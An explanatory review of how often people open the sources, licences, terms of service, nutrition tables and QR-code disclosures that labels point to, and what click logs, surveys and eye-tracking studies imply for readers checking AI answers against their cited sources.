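# Do people check the original when a label or link lets them? The evidence, and what it means for misleading AI outputs

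## What a label with a route to the original is, and how checking is measured

Companies and lawmakers often deal with the risk of misleading content by adding a short notice and a way to reach something fuller. An online shop links to its terms of sale, a food package carries a scan code, a Wikipedia sentence ends in a footnote, and a chatbot puts web links under its reply. The reasoning is generally that people who doubt the short version can read the long one. Researchers have measured how often people do this, but their methods differ a good deal in what they can detect, and the results are easy to misread without clear definitions.

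Suppose someone asks an AI system whether two medicines are safe together. The system produces a paragraph (an *AI answer*), followed by a small-print warning that the answer may contain mistakes and three links to web pages. Google's search page works in roughly this way for many questions. It places a summary, called an *AI Overview*, above the ordinary results. On a desktop computer, the summary displays up to three links, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). On a phone, the reader may see no links before tapping "Show more".

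The small print is a *label*, a short notice that gives information about the nature, origin or reliability of content or a product. Each of the three web pages is an *original*, the document, data or recording on which a shorter statement is based. When an AI answer links to a page as support, that page is also its *cited source*. The link is the *route to the original*; a scan code, a button or a postal address can also be a route. The *opening rate* is the share of exposures in which someone follows the route. An exposure may be a page view, a visit or a person, and the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which.

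*Checking* means opening the original, reading the relevant part and comparing it with the statement. A person who opens a page about drug interactions, sees a long table and closes the page has not checked the statement.

### Correcting readers and making producers careful

A label with a route to the original may help readers, who can follow the link, find the mistake and drop the false belief. It may also lead whoever produced the statement to take more care, because somebody might look. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, a review of research on laws that force companies to publish information, conclude that the effect on producers is often larger. They call it the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a guilty conscience. One of their examples is an American workplace rule on hazardous chemicals, which does not ban exposure but requires firms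 to assess the hazards and inform their workers. The rule seems to have changed employers' decisions more than employees', and to have had the most effect where a union could interpret the information.

Disclosure can also make producers behave worse. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel that the warning frees them to act on it. Loewenstein and colleagues treat this as a real possibility for doctors, accountants and investment professionals.

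A low opening rate is strong evidence that labels and links don't correct most readers individually, but much weaker evidence that they don't make producers more careful, since a few people who check may protect the rest. A company that expects journalists to test its AI answers has a reason to improve them even if ordinary users never open a link.

### The stages a reader must pass

*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an experimental study of AI disclaimers, starts from an established finding that warnings work only when people notice them, understand them and consider them relevant to the decision they are making. A link to the original adds more steps. The page has to display the link, and the reader has to notice it, open it, read and understand the relevant part, and then change their judgement. If any of these steps fails, the link does not correct the reader's judgement.

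If each rate counts only the people who completed the previous stage, multiplying the rates gives the share of readers whom the route corrects. The invented figures below show the arithmetic for 10,000 people who read the same wrong answer.

| Stage | Invented rate | Readers left |
|---|---|---|
| The page displays the links | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| The reader notices them | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| The reader opens the one that matters | 0.02 | 160 |
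| The reader reads the relevant part | 0.5 | 80 |
| The reader understands it | 0.6 | 48 |
| The reader changes their judgement | 0.7 | 34 |

Leaving out the 1.0, the product is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0034, or about 34 readers in 10,000. Only the opening rate, at 2%, looks especially bad. If every other stage worked perfectly, the result would still be only 200 in 10,000, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. Raising the opening rate alone to 10% would give 168 in 10,000. That is probably an overestimate, since people persuaded to open a link by a better design are likely to be less keen than those who opened it unprompted, and may read less carefully.

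The calculation also assumes that there is a mistake to find. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, though an unsupported claim may still be true. A reader who checks these claims at random would therefore find support on the cited page about eight times in nine. This is a fair reason to check less often, and some people do so. One respondent to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) checked at first, then stopped as trust grew with use.

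Designers can change some of these rates more easily than others. Layout largely determines whether the page displays the links and whether people notice them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compares four layouts that present the same source details but differ in how visible the sources are and how easily a reader can access them. A collapsible list is hard to notice and hard to use. A card that pops up under the cursor is easy to use but easy to miss, a footer is easy to see but harder to use, and a sidebar that scrolls with the text is easy to see and use.

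Another remedy for people not opening or reading the original is to show them the relevant passage. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Australia's national science agency. Participants judged facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanations made people faster. Accuracy with the paragraphs was comparable to accuracy with the full article, but people given explanations accepted more of the wrong answers. For complicated answers, the full article may still be the better aid.

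*HANSEL* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested a tool for checking the work of web agents (AI systems that browse the web to carry out a task) that displays the evidence beside the answer. In trials where participants reached the right verdict, they did so without leaving the interface in 23 of 46 with the tool and 2 of 42 without it.

Designers have a harder time influencing whether people understand what they read or change their minds, and the evidence on language-model explanations is a reason for caution in trying. The label's wording also matters. Kelley and colleagues had people highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. Respondents favoured instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" and cared much less for reminders that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. People who like an instruction may still not follow it. *The Transparency Trap*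 raises the concern that readers may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and become less careful.

### Four ways of measuring, and how each errs

*Self-report* is what people say about their own behaviour in a survey. It costs little, covers checking by any means, and can capture people's reasons. In May 2025 Kelley and colleagues, a team from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, asked Americans in an open question whether they check AI output; 75% of the 890 usable answers amounted to "at least sometimes". In the same month Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly how often they take each of seven steps, from reviewing the AI's sources to asking a friend. By their own account, 94.7% verified some of the time, 39 people never did and 14 always did. Much of the difference between the surveys is probably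 due to who answered and how the question was asked. A list of seven steps reminds people of checks they might otherwise forget, and anyone who reports taking even one of them counts as verifying at least sometimes.

People's memory is a poor measure of small, frequent acts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both surveyed people about their phone and internet use and recorded it automatically, and found a correlation of 0.38 between the two. Of 49 comparisons of averages, only three survey averages fell within 5% of the recorded one; 23 were too high and 23 too low. Survey error therefore has no consistent direction in general, but people may overreport checking because they feel they ought to do it. Behaviour that Chapekis and colleagues recorded in March 2025 is at least suggestive, since only about 1%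 of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a cited source.

*Laboratory tasks* let a researcher plant errors and see who catches them. They measure what people can do when asked, so they tend to overstate what people do at home. In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that instruction, ChatGPT's references, which had the highest rates, were hovered over about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. The students had no stake in why leaves change colour, and people may look harder when the question is about their own medicines or money. The percentages are also rough, with only 12 participants. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the whole task was to judge each answer against its support, so the results bear on reading and understanding,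 and hardly at all on whether people would have opened anything.

*Eye tracking* uses a camera to record where people look, for how long, and when their gaze jumps. It is the most direct measure of whether people notice a label, which clicks cannot reveal. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that people spent less time looking at the label area when the label named an AI as the author than when it named a human. But looking at a label does not prove that someone understood it, and the equipment usually confines studies to a laboratory with volunteers who know their eyes are being recorded. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), which tracked the eyes of people reading AI-assisted news, acknowledges possible bias from its campus sample.

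*Log data* are automatic records of what people clicked or visited. They capture ordinary behaviour at large scale and don't depend on memory, so they are the best evidence of whether people open the original, but they still require inference. Chapekis and colleagues followed 900 panel members who had installed software that recorded the addresses they visited. The team counted a click on a cited source when the next address matched one of the first three links in the AI Overview. This rule misses clicks on a fourth link, and it can miscount when the same page also appears among the ordinary results. The team also collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April, after the month of browsing had ended, so some summaries may have differed from those the panel saw.

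Visit logs miss some checking. A reader who compares the answer with an excerpt in a pop-up card has checked it at least in part, but the log records no visit. If better design moves evidence into the answer itself, logs will miss more of this checking, and opening rates could fall while checking rises.

### Per view, per person, per link

The same behaviour can produce very different rates, depending on the denominator. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) logged readers' clicks on references in the English edition for four weeks in 2019. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Calculating a rate for each article and then averaging across articles gave 1.1% on desktop and 0.52% on mobile. During the month, 93% of the cited web addresses received no clicks.

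The gap between the pooled and averaged figures comes from obscure articles. In an invented example, one article has 1,000 views and 2 clicks, and another has 10 views and 1 click. The pooled rate is 3 clicks in 1,010 views, or 0.3%. The averaged rate is the midpoint of 0.2% and 10%, or 5.1%. The pooled rate is closer to what happens on a typical visit, because the average gives an article that hardly anyone visits the same weight as a popular one.

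The share of people who ever check a source can be much higher than the share of visits on which someone checks. If everybody opened a cited source on 1% of visits, independently each time, about 63% of them would have opened at least one after 100 visits. That 63% could all truthfully tell a survey that they sometimes look at the sources, which explains part of the gap between surveys and logs. The rate per view is the relevant measure of whether a particular false answer gets corrected, because a reader who checked a different answer last month may not have checked this one.

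Finally, a click may have nothing to do with doubt. Piccardi and colleagues found that readers clicked references more often on short articles than on long ones (0.68% against 0.27% after matching for other features), and more often on low-quality articles. When the same article grew longer, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues think it more likely that readers wanted information the article lacked than that they distrusted the article. References about births, deaths, marriages and obituaries drew clicks, which fits this view. A participant in the interviews by Warren and colleagues likewise wanted links as "something to learn more information about".

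The opening rate is therefore an upper limit on how often people check through the links, and the true rate may be much lower. It isn't an upper limit on checking by other means, which a log of clicks on the cited links wouldn't record. A quarter of the usable answers to Kelley and colleagues described comparing AI output with other sources, often through a new search.

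## Terms of service: how many people open the document

People who buy software or join a website usually accept a contract. For software, the contract is a licence, which sets out what the buyer may do with the program and what the seller owes if it fails. Websites have terms of service, and many also have a privacy policy about what they do with personal data. A link to these documents often appears near the button that completes the purchase or sign-up.

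The software firm PC Pitstop once put a clause in its licence that offered a possible reward to people who read that far and wrote in. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) reports that four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000 prize. An opening rate can't be calculated from this without knowing how many people accepted the licence in those four months.

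### Software shoppers in January 2007

Both the 2009 working paper and the 2014 published version of *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, found that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence. Bakos and colleagues wanted to know whether enough buyers read licences to keep sellers honest for everyone else. They used data from a research company that had recruited 92,411 American households and recorded every web address they visited and the time spent on each page. The working paper used the records for January 2007 and 66 software companies, and the published version followed 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies.

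Deciding who counted as a shopper was hard, because people also visit software companies' sites for manuals, updates and help with programs they already own. The working paper used three definitions. The loosest counted everyone who viewed at least two pages on a company's site, which includes people who had no intention of buying. The next required five pages. The strictest required the visitor to start the checkout, which leaves out anyone who read the licence, disliked it and left before checkout. Bakos and colleagues also counted visits both by single browsing session and by combining all of a person's sessions with one company over the month.

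Few shoppers opened the licence, however the visits were counted. Under the loosest definition, they opened it in 55 of 120,545 sessions with companies that sold software (0.05%). Among people who reached a checkout, counted by the month, 6 of 3,534 did so (0.17%). The sample left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" during checkout, so these rates are for people who had to look for the terms themselves.

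An opening counted if it lasted at least one second. The median time on a seller's licence page was 29 seconds and the mean was 48, while the average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read. Most of those few openings were too short for the shopper to have checked the terms. Some shoppers might have learned about the terms elsewhere, so Bakos and colleagues also looked at visits to 25 popular sites that carry consumer advice or technology news. In 148,552 sessions, they found three in which a shopper looked at anything about licences. Two of those three shoppers had downloaded a free program that scans licences for worrying clauses.

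The records are now almost 20 years old and come from computers, not phones. Phones probably haven't made people more likely to read contracts, since Wikipedia's readers click references about four times as often on desktop computers as on mobile devices.

Surveys can give much higher rates. In Thomson Reuters' *Most Online Shoppers Don't Read the Fine Print, Says FindLaw.com Survey* (2015), 22% of 1,000 American adults said they read every word of online agreements and understand it thoroughly, and another 24% said they read most agreements, for a total of 46%. Counting people instead of visits explains much less of the difference here than it does for people who say they "sometimes" check AI answers, because someone who reads most agreements should open most of them. Survey results also vary a great deal with who answers. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of contracts students at Cornell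 Law School in which only 4% of online buyers claimed to generally read the terms.

### Terms that are harder to miss

In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, took the view that people might read the terms if sellers put them in front of buyers. Its principles for software contracts recommended that online sellers show the licence in a scrolling box and require the buyer to click "I agree" beside it. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) tested the idea with the same household records, this time for 47,399 households and 81 software retailers. Of the retailers, 56 linked to the licence somewhere on the site, 22 made buyers click "I agree" next to a link, and three used the scrolling box.

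Among shoppers who reached the checkout, 3 of 205 opened the licence where they had to click "I agree", against 4 of 2,786 where they didn't. The first rate is about ten times the second, but it is based on only three people. Marotta-Wurgler gives its margin of error as 0% to 3%, and even 3% is far below 46%. Averaged over all her definitions of a shopper, requiring the click raised the rate by 0.36 percentage points, or one more opening for every 278 shoppers. Once she adjusted for differences between companies, products and shoppers, the increase disappeared under the looser definitions and, among shoppers who reached the checkout, was too small to distinguish from chance.

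The scrolling box displays the text without a click, so click data can't show whether anyone wanted to read it. The median shopper spent 65 seconds on the page with the box, but that page also had fields for billing details, which probably took up most of the time.

A follow-up, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012), also measured how many clicks the licence was from the ordinary path to a purchase. The table gives the figures for visits of five or more pages, taken from the Spanish translation, *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (2017).

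| Where the licence was | Visits | Openings | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link beside an "I agree" button | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
| One click from the purchase path | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Three clicks | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four or six clicks | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

The number of clicks needed to reach a licence clearly matters in relative terms, and a seller who puts it two or three clicks from the purchase path can expect almost nobody to find it. But moving it back onto the path gets only two or three more visitors in 1,000 to open it.

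Marotta-Wurgler then asked whether the people who opened the licence acted on it. She scored each contract on 23 common terms, such as warranties and limits on liability, adding a point for each term that favoured the buyer more than the law's default rule and subtracting one for each that favoured the buyer less. She found that readers were equally likely to buy however one-sided the contract was. I take this as weak evidence that readers don't care, since the result is based on only 44 openings and a typical one lasted between 30 and 60 seconds. Many of these readers probably never reached the one-sided terms.

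When people see a link may matter more than where it appears. *The T&Cs lie over half of people tell* (2024) describes an experiment by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on an imitation social media platform. When people signed up, 3% opened the link to the platform's rules. Neither a message about why the rules matter nor renaming them "Dos and Don'ts" made a significant difference at that point. A prompt that appeared later, while people were scrolling through posts, raised the rate to between 7% and 9%. The prompt didn't measurably change what people did next. In every group, 19% to 23% of participants reported at least one post that broke the rules, and 5% to 6% shared one. Because over 90% of those who saw a prompt still didn't open the rules, even a large effect on those who did would be hard to detect in the averages.

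### The invented social network

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people notice what is in a contract, which logs can't show. The study asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, an invented social network. The terms of service gave NameDrop the user's first-born child as payment and let it share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. Of the participants, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. Everyone then had to go through the terms, which would take at least 15 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds there on average, 93% agreed, and 98% missed the clauses about the child and data sharing.

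*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who express more concern about privacy in surveys. The terms now required users to give up a kidney instead of a child, within six months and at their own expense. The results were much the same. Of the participants, 77.6% chose the quick option, and only five people spent five minutes or more on the privacy policy, which takes at least 26 minutes to read. In all, 417 participants agreed to the terms. Four mentioned the kidney when the researchers asked about concerns.

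This study also compares what the same people said and did. Participants reported spending more than 16 minutes on the privacy policy when they joined Facebook or Instagram. On NameDrop, those who opened the policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it.

There are reasons to discount the most striking figures. The older participants believed they were reviewing a new site before its launch and had been told they could delete the account afterwards, so they had little at stake. The researchers counted people as having missed a clause if they didn't mention it, but some may have noticed the kidney clause and taken it for a joke. However, the experiment made opening the policy unusually easy. It offered "Sign Up!" and "Click here to read NameDrop's privacy policy" as two equal buttons, and 22.4% chose to read the policy, over 100 times the rate in the software logs.

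### Why not reading can be reasonable

The expected benefit of reading a contract is roughly the chance that it contains a harmful clause the reader didn't expect, times the harm the clause would do, times the chance that the reader can avoid it. Reading makes sense when this benefit exceeds the value of the time it takes.

The average licence in the software study is 2,277 words long. An adult who reads 250 words a minute needs about nine minutes to read it, which is worth $3 if an hour is worth $20. To use invented figures, if one licence in 20 holds an unwelcome surprise that costs an affected buyer $30 on average, and half of buyers could switch to a product with better terms, the expected benefit of reading is 0.05 × $30 × 0.5, or 75 cents. Reading would therefore leave the buyer more than $2 worse off. The surprise would have to cost about $120 for reading to break even.

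Reading time grows with the number of documents. Gibson (2011) counted 29 contracts that came with a computer priced at $922.94. Reading them all would have taken about 7 hours and 20 minutes, which at $20 an hour adds $147 to the price. Online terms have also become longer. An analysis on the Oxford Law Blogs found that the average platform's terms grew from about 2,086 words in 1999 to 10,562 in 2025, which raised the reading time from eight minutes to 42. Someone who accepted 50 documents of the 2025 length in a year would need 35 hours to read them once, and the platforms can change the text afterwards.

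The evidence on the benefits of reading the terms is more mixed. Ayres and Schwartz asked Facebook users what they expected to find in terms they hadn't read. Users were right about many of the provisions, which suggests that reading would mostly have confirmed their assumptions. But a few provisions were worse than they expected. Readers would be looking for provisions like these, and people who are too optimistic about them will underestimate the value of reading.

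People don't think they have much power to act. Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, asked 182 undergraduates how they deal with online agreements. Besides length, prominent reasons for not reading were that the agreements are all the same and that they have no choice but to accept. A buyer can also wait to read the contract until something goes wrong. Marotta-Wurgler thinks this may often be the best course because most clauses matter only in unlikely events, although by then the buyer is bound by them.

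To some extent, people behave as though they were weighing the effort of reading against the benefit. In the software logs, visitors were about three times as likely to open the licence for free software, which people have some reason to distrust, as for software on sale (0.14% of sessions against 0.05%). They also opened the licences of small companies more often than those of large ones. Price ought to matter too, but Marotta-Wurgler found that opening stayed rare even for products costing $500 or more. I think weighing effort against benefit explains why almost nobody reads the terms better than it explains who does. Habit probably explains much of the rest. Several of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's older participants said that they were in a hurry to get into the site.

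Checking an AI answer should be worth the effort more often than reading terms of service, at least when the question matters to the reader. About one claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews lacks support on the cited page, which is a higher chance of finding a problem than most people would expect from a contract. A cited page is also often shorter than a licence, and a reader who finds no support there can stop believing the claim without needing a rival seller or a refund. The software study's figure of one or two in 1,000 therefore probably underestimates how many people will check AI answers.

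### Shorter documents

If length is the main deterrent, more people should read a shorter contract. Plaut and Bartlett tested this on a simulated music website, where they changed the agreement and its presentation to counter the beliefs that students had given as reasons for not reading. Reading increased. Shortening the agreement also significantly raised the share of people who understood it and the share who rejected it. The rise in rejections is more telling because it means that some people used what they read. Plaut and Bartlett see these results as evidence against the view that people skip contracts because they dislike mental effort. But the site was made up, and participants lost nothing by rejecting the agreement.

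People also seem to spend about a minute on terms whatever their length. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an earlier experiment, by Steinfeld, in which people who saw a 451-word policy on the screen spent close to a minute on it, enough to read a little over half at 250 words a minute. At the same speed, the 81 seconds that the older NameDrop participants spent on the 4,741-word terms was enough for about 7%, and the 48 seconds that software shoppers spent on a licence they had opened was enough for about 9%. These are averages, which a few patient readers pull upwards. A company that wants customers to learn one thing from its terms should presumably put it in the first 100 words or so.

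In the invented calculation above, a 250-word notice would take 33 cents' worth of the buyer's time for the same 75-cent benefit, provided it kept the clause that mattered. That is difficult to ensure, because if the seller chooses what goes in, that clause may well appear only in the long version. Marotta-Wurgler suggests a standard summary in the style of a food label, or a letter grade from an independent body, but warns that either would cost money and might still attract very few readers. The short text also has to reach people, and Ofcom's "Dos and Don'ts" shows that a friendlier title on the same link achieves little.

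### Why publish terms that few people open

Defenders of disclosure can make their case even if customers don't read the terms. A published contract settles what each side owes in a dispute and gives outsiders something to examine. In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms so that it would keep its licence to users' posts after they were deleted. Users seemed not to notice until a consumer blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 then joined a protest group, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation, as Plaut and Bartlett recount. An earlier lawsuit, in 2003, concerned a McAfee antivirus licence that banned customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent.

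Taylor, writing in the NYU Annual Survey, argues that this kind of publicity helps to explain why online terms are often less hostile to consumers than they could be. The Facebook case fits this argument well, because one blogger with an audience did what millions of individual users had not, with almost no effort per user. It is harder to say how often this happens, because harsh clauses that nobody publicises don't appear in the news.

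Another argument for disclosure is that autonomy requires giving people the chance to read what binds them, even if they don't take it. Marotta-Wurgler accepts that these benefits may exist but objects that they are vague, while the drawbacks are real. An extra checkout step loses some sales. A judge who sees that a seller displayed the terms clearly may assume that buyers considered them, and so be more lenient toward an abusive clause. And a disclosure rule that doesn't work can stay in place for decades and keep a better one from being adopted.

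She also points to her own earlier comparison of 515 software retailers, about half of whom showed the licence only after payment. Those licences were no harsher than the ones shown before payment. This counts against the fear that late disclosure lets sellers slip in bad terms, but it also gives no sign that showing shoppers the terms beforehand makes sellers write better ones.

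## Nutrition labels: facts on the package and facts behind a scan code

Packaged food in the United States carries a Nutrition Facts table, which lists the serving size, the calories and the amounts of fat, sugar and other nutrients. Many other countries require something similar. Shoppers can see the table on the package, whereas software buyers have to open the licence to read it.

### What shoppers say they read and what they look at

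In *Location, location, location* (2011), Graham and Jeffery used an eye-tracking camera to measure how much people look at nutrition labels. They gave 203 adults a simulated grocery trip on a computer and asked them whether they would consider buying each product. According to Nutraceuticals World (2012), participants knew the camera was following their eyes but not that the study was about nutrition. Afterwards they answered a survey about their label reading. The figures below come from Live Science's *Shoppers Pay Less Attention to Nutrition Labels Than They Think*.

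| Line of the table | Said they "almost always" look at it | Looked at it on almost all products |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 33% | 9% |
| Total fat | 31% | about 1% |
| Serving size | 26% | about 1% |
| Sugar | 24% | about 1% |
| Trans fat | 20% | about 1% |

The right-hand column uses a strict standard, so someone who checked the sugar on half the products doesn't count. Most participants did look at some of the labels, but they misjudged how consistently they did so and how far down they read. The average participant read only the top five lines.

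The position of the whole table matters too. FoodBev reports that participants read at least one part of the table 61% of the time when it was in the centre of the screen, 37% when it was on the left and 34% when it was on the right. Central tables also got over 30% more viewing time. But position doesn't explain everything. Serving size was at the top of the American table in 2010, and hardly anyone looked at it consistently, even though the calorie figure means little without it.

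These rates are probably higher than in a real shop, where shoppers usually have to pick up the package and turn it to see the table on the back or side. But someone who buys the same bread every week has no reason to reread the table, so a low rate per package doesn't mean shoppers know nothing about what they buy.

European shoppers report checking labels less than the Americans did. Trade Magazin's *European Consumers Spill the Beans on Food Labelling* describes a study of 17,300 people in six countries, in which 18% regularly looked for nutrition information, including 27% in the UK and 9% in France.

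### Symbols on the front

If people read five lines at most, a shorter label might work better. Many products now carry a symbol on the front, such as a star rating, traffic-light colors, a letter grade or a high-sugar warning.

In *To See or Not to See*, Bix, Sundar and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of American consumers as they handled real packages with and without front labels, when nobody had asked them to think about nutrition. The front labels drew more attention to nutrition information, especially when they used colour, but in some situations people used them as a shortcut and paid less attention to the full table on the back. Bix and colleagues concluded that the most important information should go on the front. *A review of nutrition labeling and food choice in the United States* describes a study by Turner and colleagues, who found that shoppers who wanted healthy food did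 not take this shortcut and spent more time on all the information. The two results are compatible if the front label replaces the table mainly for people who were not very interested in the table.

People look at front labels only briefly. *PACE Labels on Healthy and Unhealthy Snack Products* tested labels that translate calories into minutes of exercise. Participants wore eye trackers while picking real snacks off a shelf. They looked at the exercise label for an average of 0.55 seconds, longer than they looked at the price. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about two words. Warnings may suit such short glances better than figures do, since *Seeing through the forest* describes an experiment in which people needed less time and fewer looks to process them.

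Many laboratory studies give people more time to look at a label than these shoppers took. *Warning and green labels versus Nutri-Score*, which compared front-of-package labels in Israel and Germany, showed each package on a screen for five seconds, about nine times as long as the shoppers at the shelf spent on the exercise label. That design can show which label stands out, but not whether a hurried shopper would notice it.

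The evidence that front labels change what people buy is much weaker than the evidence that people see them. In a comparison of several labels, including traffic lights, consumers liked Australia's Health Star Rating best, but it did not lead to healthier choices. *How to nudge students toward healthier snacks?* also notes that looking at health labels doesn't consistently lead to healthier choices. Eye-tracking studies find that people are more likely to buy the products they look at for longer, but people also look longer at what they already mean to buy, so it is hard to attribute the link to the label. Front labels could still improve diets without changing anyone's choices if manufacturers change their recipes to earn a better grade.

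### Bioengineered food behind a scan code

In 2016 Congress required American food manufacturers to disclose bioengineered ingredients, which contain genetic material that scientists have modified in ways conventional breeding could not achieve. Manufacturers could make the disclosure in words, with a symbol, or through a digital link such as a QR code, which a phone camera reads to open a web page. Beside the code, the package had to carry the words "Scan here for more food information" or an equivalent.

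Those words don't mention bioengineering. A shopper who ignores the printed table still knows roughly what it contains, but one who ignores the code may not know that there is a disclosure.

The law also required a study of whether shoppers could reach the disclosure this way. *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017), done by outside researchers for the US Department of Agriculture, combined fieldwork with an online discussion. The fieldwork covered a tribal region in the Southwest, rural Appalachia, rural Vermont and a Midwestern city, and included 40 in-depth conversations, more than 75 observations of shoppers and visits to 42 shops. Another 994 people described online any obstacles they expected and rated one another's comments. The researchers recruited only people with a potential interest in bioengineered food, so indifference can't explain much of what they saw.

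Online, 62% mentioned no obstacle. When researchers watched people try, technical problems stopped "nearly all" of them from reaching the information. The study gives no exact count of successes, but it does give figures for several of the steps on the way:

- **Recognising the code.** Of the 40 people interviewed in depth, 29 didn't know what a QR code was. The rest knew but didn't connect it with food information. One man used the codes for coupons, and a mother of two used them for scrapbooks.
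- **Having the equipment.** Only one of the 40 had a phone that could scan without an extra app. None of the 42 shops had a scanner that customers could use for the codes.
- **Scanning.** Among those observed, 85% struggled with the apps, and 40% had trouble with apps that carried advertisements. One woman searched for a scanner and tried to download an app for fitness trackers.
- **Loading the page.** In one large shop, a page took 90 seconds to open over the shop's own Wi-Fi. A young woman elsewhere gave up after two attempts, thinking that the link was broken.

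Calling the number on the package was no better. One researcher who called got an answer six weeks later, in a voicemail left at 6 a.m. on a Saturday.

"Nearly all" is not a national estimate, because the researchers chose places where they expected trouble, and three of the four had poor broadband. The study also came just before Apple built QR scanning into the iPhone's camera, which removed the need for an app. The researchers thought that most consumers could reach the information with the right education and tools. The finding about recognition is harder to explain by the choice of places or by old phones, because people who don't think a code has anything to do with food won't scan it on any phone.

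### The courts reject the scan code

After reading the study, the Secretary of Agriculture decided that digital links alone would not give consumers sufficient access (USDA, 2024). The department's December 2018 rule still kept the QR code as an option and added another that lets shoppers send a text message and receive the disclosure in reply.

Natural Grocers, a grocery chain, and other plaintiffs sued in July 2020. In September 2022 a federal district court in California ruled for them on both options because the department had not fixed the problem its own study had found. But the court left the rules in force while the department reconsidered, and Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the department didn't ask for public comments until April 2024. The plaintiffs appealed, and on 31 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins* that the district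 court should have struck down both options. It told the district court to do so from a future date.

The district court issued that order on 3 August 2026. From 1 January 2028, neither a QR code nor a text-message service on its own will satisfy the law, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). Manufacturers who rely on either one will have to print the words or the symbol, unless the department adopts a valid replacement first. The court refused the department's request for another year, reasoning that delay would prolong the inadequate access. The department is now doing more research on access to digital disclosures, according to Keller and Heckman's *Court Sets Jan. 1, 2028, Deadline for Bioengineered Food Labeling Changes*.

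### Do shoppers scan now that their phones can?

The industry argues that the 2017 study is out of date. Consumer Brands Association's *The State of Digital Disclosure and Smart Packaging* (2026) reports that 91% of Americans owned a smartphone in 2025, up from 77% in the department's study, and that 64% of consumers have scanned a QR code while shopping in a physical store. The association represents food manufacturers and runs SmartLabel, a system of product pages behind QR codes, so it has an interest in the answer. It is probably right, though, that equipment and apps are much smaller obstacles to access than they were.

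The 64%, however, counts people who have ever scanned a code in a shop, and doesn't show how often they do it. spiritsEUROPE's *Digital labels* (2022), a drinks-industry survey, has the same problem. In it, 75% of respondents in five European countries said they had scanned a code on food or drink, and nearly half said they did so regularly.

Measured scanning is much rarer. In *To Scan or Not to Scan*, Li and Messer (2019) ran an experimental oyster market in which only 1.2% of participants scanned the QR code with their own device. When the researchers lent them a phone that could scan, 52.6% used it. The lent phone removed the trouble of finding an app, as a modern phone does, but lending it also hinted that people should use it. Among shoppers today with a capable phone and no such hint, the scanning rate is probably somewhere between 1.2% and 52.6%.

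*Using QR codes to access food information* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 3,420 people in Bulgaria, Germany and Spain chose between pairs of foods. Some products showed everything on the label, and others put one kind of information behind a QR code that participants could open with a click. Participants opened 24% of the codes. Only 4% opened all of them, and 37% opened none.

The other 63% opened at least one code, almost the same as the association's figure of 64% for Americans who have scanned one in a shop. A figure like that is therefore consistent with people ignoring three codes out of four. People probably ignore an even larger share in shops, because taking out a phone is more trouble than clicking.

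The regressions in the experiment's *Appendix A List of products* show that people also became less likely to open a code with each successive choice, by almost one percentage point each time, or roughly 13 points between the first choice and the sixteenth. A weekly shop often involves more than 16 products. People were most likely to open codes for nutrition facts, by 11 points over codes for storage instructions. They were no more likely to open codes for ingredients than codes for storage, which is a bad sign for a law that requires disclosure about ingredients.

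### What the code loses

The printed table and the code can be compared only roughly, because the figures come from different experiments. American participants read at least part of a printed table between 34% and 61% of the time, depending on its position. European participants opened a code 24% of the time when it took one click, and American oyster buyers did so 1.2% of the time when they had to use their own phone. The extra step deters some readers even when it is easy, and nearly all of them when it is awkward.

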